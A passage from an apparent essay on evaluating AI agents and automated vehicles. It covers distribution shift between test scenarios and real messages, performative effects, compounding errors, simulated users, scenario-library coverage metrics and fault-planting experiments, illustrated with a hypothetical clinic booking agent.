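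Developers can measure the test failure rate directly. They can estimate d from samples of test scenarios and real messages without knowing the right response to any of them. Before release, the clinic might use messages that receptionists have handled, though these may differ from what patients will write to an agent.

Nobody can measure λ before deployment, because that requires deployment cases together with the right responses. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the problems they consider, where some rule works well in both settings. That expectation fails when the right response changes between testing and deployment. If requests like the father's make up 5 percent of both tests and messages, and the new policy reverses the right answer to all of them, any rule must be wrong about each such request in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 5 percent, however closely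 the tests resemble the inbox.

Estimating d from samples also adds an error term:

4 × √((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) ÷ m)

where m is the number of cases from each setting, δ is the accepted chance of error, and v measures how flexible the class of rules is (its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension). For a class with v = 100, which is tiny next to a language model, keeping this term below 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence would take more than 20 million messages. The bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a source of numbers to quote.

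### Telling test scenarios from real messages

The theory does suggest a practical measurement. Ben-David and colleagues show that developers can estimate a simpler version of d by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. The clinic's developers would mix equal numbers of test scenarios and logged messages, train a classifier to guess where each came from, and check it on cases it had not seen. The estimate is

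divergence = 2 × (1 − share of tests misclassified − share of messages misclassified)

The divergence ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess, to 2, when it makes no mistakes. A classifier that labels a case a test if the moral feature is stated, and a real message otherwise, would misclassify 10 percent of the tests and 30 percent of the messages, for a divergence of 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.3) = 1.2.

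The same classifier can supply the importance weights. In a balanced mixture, 70 of every 80 unstated cases are real messages, so a well-calibrated classifier gives them odds of 7 to 1 of being real. For stated cases the odds are 30 to 90, or 1/3. These odds match the weights in the table. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) instead fits a separate statistical model to each set of prompts, and predicts a language model's score on a new benchmark from its results on an old one. Learned weights help when nobody has sorted the cases by hand, but they rely on the same two assumptions.

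A classifier may also rely on differences that don't matter. Generated scenarios tend to have tidy punctuation and complete sentences, and a classifier could distinguish them from patients' messages by these features alone. The divergence would then be close to 2 even if the moral situations were identical. But if one message in 1,000 comes from a teenager seeking privacy and no test scenario does, that difference adds only 0.002 to the divergence. The classifier also uses only the text, so it can't detect a change in the right response.

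Experiments on real prompts show that the measured size of a distribution shift is a poor guide to how much it harms performance. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a public collection of a million queries to OpenAI models. They trained small models on prompts from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged each model against an "oracle" version trained on prompts from the same source as the test. They measured the similarity of the prompts with MAUVE, which averaged 0.96 for random samples of the same collection and approaches 0 for very different texts.

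| Training prompts came from | Similarity to test prompts | Comparisons lost to the oracle | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| earlier months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| other groups of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| other places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Prompts from different groups of users were the most alike, yet the models trained on the wrong group lost almost every comparison that was not a tie. The study's design explains part of the contrast with the comparison over time, where the oracle's training data also included earlier months, so the two models had more in common. The study also examined training on the wrong prompts rather than testing on them. Still, it gives the clinic good reason not to treat a low divergence as proof that a test score will hold in deployment.

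The classifier may be most useful for finding gaps in the generated scenarios. Developers can read the messages it most confidently identifies as real and ask how they differ from the generated ones. Some will differ only in spelling, but others may describe situations the generator never produces.

### Tests that go out of date

A test set that once matched deployment can stop matching it. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran 19 open models on 12 collections of dated questions, including news, patents and medical papers, and checked how well each model's score on one year's questions predicted its score on a later year's.

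The prediction error grew steadily with the age of the questions. Predicting next year's score from the latest year alone reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years, as most benchmarks do. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, predicting the next month's score from twelve-month-old questions produced more than twice the error of using one-month-old questions.

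Two GPT-5.6 models did better on newer questions than older ones when the topic was news, but worse when it was scientific citations. A developer therefore can't correct for a test's age by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

None of these tasks involve moral judgment, and the moral questions in a clinic's inbox may change more slowly than patents do. But the agent's tasks may change quickly. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that old public chats predicted ordinary failures far better than failures linked to agent work. Recording when each scenario was written takes little effort and would let the clinic check whether its older scenarios still predict failures.

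### When users respond to the agent

Deployment itself causes some shifts. If patients discover that the agent gives earlier appointments to people who write "urgent", more of them will write it, and the word will become a weaker sign of danger. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a theory of such effects. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

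They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when a model with parameters θ is in use. The quantity that matters is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on cases from D(θ)

Testing a new agent on last year's log measures the average loss of θ_new on cases from D(θ_old), or how well the new agent would have handled the cases the old agent received. This equals the new agent's average loss on cases from D(θ_new) only if patients behave the same way with both agents. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the developer generally does not know how D depends on θ.

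A natural response is to keep retraining on the latest log. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the cases, and if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped). If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. The loss of a large neural network is not bowl-shaped, so the clinic has no such guarantee. Attackers adapt too, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats adversarial attacks as a form of the same problem.

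People also change how much freedom they give an agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the longest working sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The Decoder reported in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that new users let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. If the clinic tested its agent with a receptionist approving every change, and the receptionist later stops checking, mistakes that used to be caught will reach patients.

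### When the agent creates its own situations

An agent's actions also determine what it sees next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses programs that learn to copy an expert. Suppose such a program errs with probability ε in situations that the expert's actions lead to. Over T steps on its own, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average, because one mistake may lead to a situation the expert never encountered, where the program may keep making mistakes.

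Suppose the developers test the clinic's agent on single messages from conversations that receptionists handled well, and it errs on 1 percent of them. In a ten-message conversation, it would average 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 mistakes if its errors were independent. In the worst case, where one mistake leads to others, the average would be 10² × 0.01 = 1. The number of mistakes grows much more slowly with conversation length when the agent can easily recover within a few steps, so a quick way to undo a booking reduces the risk of further mistakes as well as the immediate harm.

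Ross and colleagues note that when nobody knows how an agent's environment will respond, the only way to sample the situations the agent creates is to run it. Their training method, DAgger, runs the agent, collects an expert's choice of action for each situation it reaches, and adds those choices to the training data. Testers can do something similar by having staff judge the agent in conversations shaped by its own replies.

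Language models can also become less accurate when the record of their earlier answers contains errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns, then altered this record to contain a chosen share of errors. The higher that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it.

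That result leaves the question open for conversations. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier errors in a conversation can still cause newer models to make mistakes, even on problems they would otherwise answer confidently. The rank correlation between success on a problem with and without earlier errors was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. A good score on fresh conversations is therefore weak evidence of how some agents will behave after a mistake.

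Testing whole conversations before release requires someone to play the patient, and developers usually use another language model for this. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with language models.

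The simulated customers were more polite and gave more information at the start. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. This would skew the clinic's tests in the most misleading direction. A simulated Ms Okafor might announce her chest pain in the first line, so the test would no longer check whether the agent can notice the danger without being told.

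The developers can't simply subtract 14 points from the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) worked with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that simulated users made an agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulator to behave more like a person in a small trial, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every area the agent will work in.

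## Scenario libraries for automated driving

To compare tests with deployment, developers need a record of what happens in deployment. Makers of automated vehicles can get one before they release a vehicle by filming human drivers on the same roads. Researchers turn such recordings into scenario libraries and have devised several ways to measure what a library covers.

### From recorded traffic to a library

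A library starts from a stated operating domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires the manufacturer to set the domain's boundaries using conditions such as rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, type of road and geographical area. The vehicle must recognise these conditions itself and stop safely when it reaches a boundary.

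The library's makers then choose scenario categories. The category "cut-in" includes every case in which another vehicle changes lanes and ends up directly ahead of the ego vehicle, the vehicle from whose perspective the scenario is described. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so the number of possible cut-ins is practically infinite. De Gelder and colleagues therefore count categories and tags rather than individual cut-ins. A tag adds a condition, for example that a third vehicle on the left prevents the ego vehicle from moving over. The researchers suggest describing the operating domain with the international standard ISO 34503 and taking the matching tags from ISO 34504.

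*scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024) describes a database that extracts scenarios automatically from recorded drives. The software finds junctions and roundabouts, cuts each drive into segments according to the road layout, and detects how pairs of road users interact in each segment. It stores every recorded case and, for each type of case, the distributions of parameters such as speed. Testers can replay a recording in simulation or draw new parameter values from those distributions.

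Replays can go wrong when the system under test does something the original driver did not. If it brakes, the recorded car behind it carries on and hits it, causing a collision that never happened. Schuldes and colleagues therefore let a driver model take over the other vehicles when such a conflict arises. The clinic's developers would have a similar problem if they replayed a logged conversation, because the patient's next message responds to what the receptionist wrote, not the agent.

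### Counting tags

De Gelder and colleagues' first metric measures how well the collected scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the operating domain:

tag coverage = (sum of min(n, N) over all pairs of a tag and a category) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N is the number of scenarios in the category that have the tag, n is the number the developers want for each category-tag pair, and min(n, N) is the smaller of the two. Suppose a library has two categories and two tags, and n is 10.

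| | Truck nearby | Vehicle on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 10 | 4 |
| Overtaking | 25 | 0 |

The four pairs contribute 10, 4, 10 and 0, or 24 out of a possible 40, so coverage is 0.6. The 15 surplus scenarios in the third pair add nothing, which means developers can't make up for a missing combination by collecting more of a common one. But the total doesn't show whether a combination is missing. Six scenarios in each pair would also give 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6, so developers should publish the count for each pair as well.

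The score also depends on how many scenarios the developers want for each pair. The same library scores 0.75 if they want one and 0.39 if they want 25. De Gelder and colleagues do not say what score is high enough. They point out that full coverage may be neither possible nor necessary, since cut-ins hardly ever happen on a single-lane road.

Some newer metrics combine several scores into one, and the weights can hide a gap in coverage. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates scenario generators from 0.1 to 1 on each of six aspects of the operating domain and averages the ratings. A generator with the top rating on five aspects and the lowest for pedestrians and cyclists would score 0.85. *WM-Cov* (2026) combines coverage of individual features with coverage of pairs of features, because failures often come from interactions between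 context and behaviour. A test set that covers all the individual features but only half the pairs scores 75 percent if the two parts have equal weight, and 95 percent if individual features get nine tenths of the weight.

### Moments that fit no category

De Gelder and colleagues tried their metrics on HighD, a set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle, searched for ten categories of scenario, such as cut-ins, overtaking and a leading vehicle slowing down, and found more than 200,000 scenarios. Each of the 18 tags appeared at least ten times in every category, so tag coverage was 100 percent for n = 10. The rarest combination had 12 scenarios.

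Their second metric measures how much of the recorded driving the categories account for:

time coverage = (sum of min(n, M) over all recorded moments) ÷ (n × number of moments)

M is the number of scenarios in progress at a given moment. With n = 1, time coverage is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario. For HighD, this was only about 75 percent. In the remaining quarter, there was either no other vehicle or none doing anything on the list.

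The researchers note that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise time coverage to 100 percent. This would require no new recordings and add hardly any detail about the missing quarter. The category is so broad that it would include both an empty road and a road with a ladder across it. Developers can always reach 100 percent on this metric by naming whatever is left over. The 75 percent result is more useful because it shows which recordings someone should review before deciding whether they need their own category.

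Adding categories can also lower tag coverage. If the small library above gained a third category with no tagged scenarios, its tag coverage would fall from 0.6 (24 ÷ 40) to 0.4 (24 ÷ 60). Developers who report only one of the two metrics can therefore improve it while making the other worse.

A third metric concerns road users:

actor coverage = (relevant road users with a main part in at least one scenario) ÷ (all relevant road users)

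For HighD, this was 100 percent for vehicles up to 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but not for those up to 15 metres ahead, because in traffic jams the vehicle in front of the leading vehicle can be that close, and it had no main role in any scenario category. Vehicles two lanes away never had a main role either. A fourth metric measures how much of the time each road user spends near the ego vehicle is spent as part of a scenario, since a vehicle might pass close by without being in any scenario and enter one only when it is far away.

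All of these figures depend on correct detection, and software that reports cut-ins that never happened will raise the coverage. The metrics also consider only what is in the data, so a motorcycle that the drone failed to track would not count as uncovered. De Gelder and colleagues treat missing data under completeness, which requires that the recordings contain all relevant details of the operating domain and that the scenarios describe all relevant details in the recordings. They leave measuring either to future research, along with the gap between the stated domain and the conditions that vehicles actually encounter.

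### Situation coverage

Alexander and colleagues start from a list of possible situations instead of recordings. In their example, the roads at a simulated junction can lead north, south, east or west, which gives 15 junction shapes. The car under test can meet another car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian. The list has 15 + 4 = 19 items if the tests must include every shape and every kind of road user, and 15 × 4 = 60 items if the car must meet every kind of road user at every shape of junction.

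Macro situation coverage concerns what the test as a whole contains, such as whether there are trees on the map. Micro situation coverage concerns the small-scale situations that arise during a run, such as following another vehicle at a fixed distance. A map with a lorry and a T-junction might satisfy a macro criterion even if the car never meets the lorry at the junction, while a micro criterion requires that they meet there. Micro coverage is harder to achieve because testers can't fully predict what will happen in a run, but tests that pose no challenge are also less likely to satisfy it.

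Testers could complete all 60 items and still miss a fault. For example, a car that doesn't allow for how far a turning lorry swings out may pass if the lorry comes from a harmless direction, since the list doesn't specify directions. Alexander and colleagues therefore see little value in a coverage metric without a supporting theory, meaning a reason to believe that the uniformity hypothesis is at least close to true for the metric's categories. The theory could come from situations that have caused trouble for similar systems, an abstract model of how such a robot works, or a systematic breakdown of its environment. Experiments with planted faults can expose a criterion's weaknesses, but they are unlikely to justify a safety-critical claim on their own.

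Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) give an example of such reasoning in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. When a car pulls out of a driveway in front of a vehicle in the nearest lane, they expect the same outcome whether the road has two, three, four or five lanes in that direction, because the interaction happens mainly in the nearest lane. Parked cars that block the view may change the outcome, so the scenario needs separate variations that include them.

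### Waymo's library

Waymo operates a ride-hailing service without human drivers. Kusano and colleagues describe its tests involving surprising actions by other road users. To build the scenario library, Waymo's engineers combine types of road user, positions and manoeuvres, then remove combinations that are outside the operating domain or could not lead to a conflict. They compare the rest with crash records and recordings of crashes and near-crashes. When Waymo's test vehicles encounter a conflict that the library lacks, the engineers add it.

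Kusano and colleagues claim that the resulting database "converges to a representative set" of such scenarios for a given operating domain. They attribute this to repeated rounds of additions and more than ten years of road testing. These make the claim plausible, but a falling number of new scenario types per million miles would be stronger evidence, and one could then apply a stopping rule like the coupon-collector criterion to that number.

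Waymo's engineers use "representative" to mean that the set should exercise every kind of response the vehicle needs in its domain. They don't weight the scenarios by frequency or use them to estimate a crash rate. They also see no need for many conflicts that are very easy or impossible to avoid, since these would not help distinguish good driving from bad.

Waymo had to expand its scenario library when it moved from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The engineers started from the Chandler scenarios, dropped those with roundabouts, which the new domain did not include, and searched new driving data for gaps. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. Riders on scooters and skateboards passed fast and close 17 times as often in the new areas. The old library included riders on the road and in crosswalks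 but did not adequately cover riders who suddenly left one. The engineers added scenarios for these riders, for pedestrians breaking away from a crowd, and for a person jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

A scenario library that has converged for one domain may still have gaps in another. Dangerous conflicts were too rare in the new recordings to count directly, so the engineers used substitutes such as pedestrian density. A company that moved its agent from a general clinic to a children's clinic could similarly count messages from teenagers before it had any record of the conflicts they raise.

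Waymo's oracle compares the automated vehicle with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. Within each group of related scenarios, the vehicle must do at least as well as the model at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries. This standard is demanding because, in reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk when it was responding to someone else's action. The clinic could compare its agent with an experienced receptionist in the same way, but collisions are easy to recognise, while receptionists may disagree about whether a decision was fair.

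### What driving rules require

The EU regulation sets a minimum list of tests, including lane keeping, junctions, crossing pedestrians and cut-ins, where these fall within the vehicle's operating domain. Manufacturers must also generate other scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" and document their method. The selected test cases must provide "sufficient test coverage" of scenarios, parameters and environmental influences. Authorities may set minimum coverage thresholds when they assess the results, but these provisions specify no percentage. The manufacturer must also satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains safely under control in untested conditions within its operating domain.

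The regulation suggests an indicative limit on overall risk of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. Manufacturers must show that the system will not increase risk compared with human driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. Good average results therefore can't make up for poor behaviour around cyclists, for example.

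One explicitly moral provision prohibits the system from weighing people by their personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. Testers could check this with pairs of scenarios that differ only in the age of the person at risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds separate specifications for automated valet parking, including validation through selected scenarios. Parking is also the first use for which the Commission is lifting the limit of 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. These systems have an unusually narrow operating domain because they work in parking areas at very low speed.

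International standards are also flexible about coverage. According to Kusano and colleagues, ISO 34502 lets developers set either a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour or a standard based on a competent driver, and it suggests grouping scenarios when there are too many combinations of parameters. They also cite ISO 21448, which concerns maximising the coverage of "known hazardous scenarios". Developers could meet that goal and still miss a hazardous scenario that nobody has identified. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 requires well-defined coverage of the operating domain but leaves the boundaries between categories to more specific standards or expert judgment.

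In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them is UN Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. A meeting record on the site describes the drafts as relying less on strict pass-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe).

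The European Commission has proposed guidance on judging coverage under these rules. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), assessors would consider the operating environment, the vehicle's behavioural competencies, the types of scenario, compliance with the rules of the road, and how these four depend on one another. According to a footnote, none of the four can robustly document coverage alone. This seems a sensible model for the clinic, which could keep separate lists of kinds of message, skills the agent needs, moral situations and clinic policies. Tests that cover every policy, for example, might never require the agent to notice a danger that nobody points out.

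### Applying these methods to moral scenarios

No record of moral situations is as complete as a video of traffic. A drone captures every vehicle in view, whether or not anyone thinks it matters. The clinic's log contains what people wrote and what staff did in the booking system, but it may contain nothing about the patient who lost an appointment and became ill. Detecting an unfair request also takes judgment about who stands to lose and why, whereas software can detect one car cutting in front of another from their positions.

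The clinic could still adapt time coverage by measuring the share of logged messages that fit at least one of its moral categories. If 300 of 2,000 messages do, coverage is 15 percent. The developers could raise it to 100 percent by adding a category called "routine, no moral issue", but this would repeat the problem with "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle". It would also be riskier here, because Ms Okafor's message confirming her appointment could easily end up in the routine category. It would be better to have people read a random sample of the routine messages. If they read 300 and find no moral issue in any of them, the rule of three puts the share of routine messages that contain one below about 1 percent, provided the readers didn't miss any.

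Actor coverage may be even more useful. The developers could list everyone affected by a sample of logged requests and calculate the share who have a main part in at least one scenario. The list would include Ms Okafor, even though she takes no part in the practice manager's conversation with the agent.

People also disagree about moral tags. In the HighD experiment, a vehicle counted as "faster" if its speed exceeded the ego vehicle's by more than 5 metres per second. "Vulnerable" and "unfair" have no such threshold. Suppose one reader of the clinic's messages produced the four counts in the small library, 10, 4, 25 and 0, and a second reader accepted only 4 of the messages in the first count of 10. Coverage would fall from 0.6 to 18 ÷ 40 = 0.45, although the messages had not changed. The developers should have several people apply the tags and report the range of results.

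The micro form of situation coverage needs some adjustment for agents. If a simulated car never meets the lorry, the test has not happened, and the tester can run it again. If the clinic agent never opens Ms Okafor's message, it has not met the situation in the micro sense, but failing to look may be what it did wrong. Discarding such runs would remove some of the worst failures. The developers should record whether the message was available, whether the agent read it and what the agent then did.

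A general-purpose agent may have no stated operating domain, and "messages and bookings" is too vague to serve as one. Once the clinic has set narrower limits, it could test whether the agent recognises requests outside them and passes those requests to staff. But handing over a request can be less safe than stopping a car. If a message about chest pain arrives at midnight and the agent leaves it for reception, the delay could cause harm. The clinic would therefore need to decide in advance what the agent should do at each boundary.

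## Experiments on whether higher coverage finds more failures

Raising a coverage score takes work, and developers want to know whether doing so exposes more failures. Researchers can test this by planting known faults in a system and counting how many each test set finds. They have done this with ordinary software for more than thirty years, and more recently with simulated cars and small language models.

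### Planting faults and counting them

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, reviewed twelve software studies and found that ten followed much the same procedure:

1. Make faulty versions of a program by hand, by restoring old bugs, or with a mutation tool.
2. Draw many test sets from a pool of tests, stopping each at a chosen size or coverage level.
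3. Measure the coverage of each set, or its size if the coverage was fixed.
4. Work out what share of the faulty versions each set detects.

The clinic's developers could make 20 faulty copies of their agent, draw a thousand test sets from a pool of scenarios, and see whether the sets that cover more pairs of values expose more of the faulty copies.

Larger test sets usually have higher coverage, which complicates the comparison. Random sets of 20 scenarios cover about 88 percent of the clinic's 133 pairs of values on average, and random sets of 100 cover nearly all of them. The larger sets would also find more faults even if the pairs had nothing to do with the faults, because they contain more tests. Researchers therefore try to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of size, but they disagree about how.

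### Results for ordinary software

*Experiments on the Effectiveness of Dataflow- and Controlflow-Based Test Adequacy Criteria* (Hutchins, Foster and colleagues, 1994), a Siemens study, used seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines. Ten people planted faults like those they had seen in real programs, and the study kept 130 of these faults. One of its two criteria was edge coverage, a slightly stricter form of branch coverage. For each fault and each criterion, the researchers built about 5,000 test sets by drawing tests at random and keeping only those that raised coverage.

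| Edge coverage | Average number of tests | Chance of detecting the fault | Average advantage over random sets of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91–93% | 7.6 | 28% | 40% |
| 95–97% | 9.7 | 35% | 50% |
| 99–100% | 12.6 | 46% | 75% |

Random sets had to be more than two and a half times as large to match the sets with nearly full coverage, so the advantage was not just due to size. But even the sets with nearly full coverage missed the fault more than half the time, and these averages leave out 24 faults that hardly any test set detected.

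The researchers had already discarded more than 55 faults because almost no test in the pool could detect them, and more than 113 because too many tests could. Discarding them was reasonable, since such faults can't show which method is better. But the results therefore apply to faults of middling difficulty, while a developer worried about rare moral disasters cares most about faults that are hard to detect.

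Hutchins and colleagues concluded that low coverage is a good sign of inadequate testing, but that full coverage doesn't reliably show that testing is adequate. After writing an initial pool of tests, they added more to reach code that the first ones had rarely or never exercised. For 73 of the 130 faults, the added tests were more than twice as likely as the initial ones to detect the fault. The clinic could likewise use its coverage record to decide which new scenarios to write.

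Inozemtseva and Holmes studied much larger programs, with up to 724,000 lines of Java. They drew 31,000 random test sets of fixed sizes from the developers' own tests and measured how many automatically generated mutants each set caught. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants caught was low to moderate, and stricter coverage criteria were no better at predicting which sets caught more. They advise using coverage to find neglected parts of a program, but not as a target.

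Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that comparing random test sets of a fixed size is misleading. Developers don't set out to write a particular number of tests. Coverage and size also rise together, so holding size constant necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and faults found. In studies that record whether a test set finds one particular fault, even a perfect relationship can't produce a correlation much above 0.8, and the maximum is about 0.58 if 90 percent of the sets find the fault. Readers who expect a strong relationship to score close to 1 will mistake it for a moderate one.

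Chen and colleagues instead simulated a developer choosing tests. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they drew tests at random, kept those that raised coverage, and compared the result with a random set of the same size. On average, the sets chosen for coverage were more likely to find the fault. However, sets that stopped growing once coverage was complete missed many faults that the developers' full test sets had caught. Choosing tests first for coverage and then for the mutants they caught worked best.

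These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies examined different questions. Inozemtseva and Holmes examined whether a random test set that happens to have higher coverage finds more faults than another random set of the same size. The Siemens experiment and the one by Chen and colleagues examined whether deliberately choosing tests for coverage helps. A clinic with 5,000 generated scenarios and time to judge 100 of them has to make that kind of choice, so the evidence favours picking scenarios that fill gaps in coverage. This evidence is indirect, though, because the studies measured coverage of code, while the clinic's table lists features of situations.

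### Simulated cars

Situation coverage is closer to the clinic's table because it counts kinds of external situations. Researchers at the University of York have compared situation coverage with random generation in three trials.

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) compared coverage-guided and random testing on a simple road network built with the simulation library MASON. The car had to reach a target without hitting anything or leaving its lane. The researchers described each map by three distances: from the start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Splitting each distance into six levels gave 216 cells. The coverage-guided method generated maps at random but ran only those that filled an empty cell. The random method ran every map it generated, for the same computing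 time. The researchers tried each map with seven planted faults in turn, such as halving the distance at which the car could see road markings, and repeated the comparison five times.

The coverage-guided method filled about 80 percent of the cells and the random method filled 36 percent, but both found all seven faults. The average coverage-guided map exposed 5.05 faults, compared with 4.50 for the average random map. In further experiments at different levels of effort, coverage accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in how often runs exposed a fault.

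The choice of faults may explain much of this. Hawkins and Alexander planted 20 faults but used only the seven that were easiest to trigger. The car crashed or strayed in about a third of runs even without a planted fault, so subtler faults would have been hard to tell apart from these accidents. One random map in five exposed all seven faults. With faults that easy to find, the random method had little room to do worse.

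The choice of cells matters too. The coverage-guided method had its largest advantage, 16 percentage points, on two faults that appear only when the car overtakes. Overtaking is more likely on a long journey, and one of the three distances made the method include long journeys. The other distances were less closely related to any of the faults. A developer who adds a factor to a list should therefore have some reason to think it affects how the system fails.

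*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) used CARLA, a more realistic simulator. A car that relied on a camera to spot other vehicles met another car at a T-junction. The simulations could vary the two cars' routes, with 12 pairings, and eight features of the weather and road, each with six levels. The researchers planted three faults, one at a time, in the software that decides when to brake. Depending on the fault, the car needed 95 percent confidence that it was seeing another car, ignored cars outside the middle of the image, or reacted only when the other car was extremely close. They ran 100 simulations for each fault and method, in five sets of 20.

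| Planted fault | Crashes in 100 random runs | Crashes in 100 coverage-guided runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Needs 95% confidence | 69 | 58 |
| Ignores cars outside the middle | 54 | 51 |
| Reacts only at very close range | 40 | 37 |

Random generation produced more crashes with every fault, but two of the three gaps are tiny. Even a gap as large as 69 crashes against 58 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the methods were equally good. Both methods also revealed all three faults, in that crashes rose above the 30 that happened anyway.

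Tahir and Alexander see a different benefit in situation coverage, which is that it spreads the runs evenly over the 12 pairings of routes and so makes the failure rate for each pairing more trustworthy. This is a sensible reason to use it, but 100 runs leave only about eight per pairing. If the car crashed in four of eight runs, its true failure rate for that pairing could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent.

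Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that these faults were too easy to find and repeated the trial with milder ones. For example, the car now needed 80 percent confidence, closer to its normal 70 percent. Random generation again revealed more failures, although they had expected coverage to do better. With the milder version of the close-range fault, the coverage-guided runs produced 27 crashes, fewer than with no fault. The fault is unlikely to have made the car safer, so chance probably affected the counts at least as much as the fault did.

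### Why three-way tests did better

Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) had better results with coverage in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, which compared three ways of testing automated driving. Combinatorial tests, which cover combinations of values, were compared with random tests and search-based tests. All three methods used the same model of the environment and the same number of tests, to make the comparison as fair as possible. According to a passage that NIST quotes, tests that covered every three-way combination could find all the types of fault, while random and search-based tests did not find them all in every experiment.

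NIST develops tools for combinatorial testing, and its page collects work that supports the method, so readers shouldn't take it as a balanced survey. The page quotes Birkemeyer and colleagues (2022), who found that choosing driving scenarios by the interactions they covered greatly reduced the number of tests without making them worse at catching deliberately introduced faults.

The results conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. Klück and colleagues checked whether each type of fault appeared at all. By that standard, the first two York trials were ties, since both methods found every planted fault. In CARLA, random generation did better only on the number of crashes.

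The coverage-guided method in CARLA also required much less than three-way coverage. It counted how often it had used each route pairing and each level of weather separately, and favoured values it had used less often. But 100 random draws would almost certainly include all of these values anyway. Neither method could try more than 100 of the about 20 million full combinations (12 × 6⁸). The two methods may therefore have had almost the same coverage, in which case there was little reason to expect them to find different faults.

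The clinic agent illustrates when three-way coverage would matter. Suppose covering every triple of values takes 60 scenarios, and the developers plant two faults in separate copies of the agent. One copy gives in whenever management issues an order, which happens in a third of all combinations. Sixty random scenarios are practically certain to expose this fault, so it can't show whether three-way coverage works better than random selection.

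The other copy fails only when another patient is affected, fairness conflicts with the clinic's interest and there is danger to life. This is one of 48 possible combinations (4 × 4 × 3). The three-way set always includes it, so it will expose the fault if the agent fails every time the combination occurs. Sixty random scenarios have a 72 percent chance of including it (1 − (47/48)⁶⁰). If there were ten different faults this narrow, random testing would miss about three.

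Counting failures would hide this difference. The 60 random scenarios contain the fatal combination 1.25 times on average, which may be as often as the three-way set does, but they sometimes contain it three times or not at all. Repeats raise the failure count without revealing anything new.

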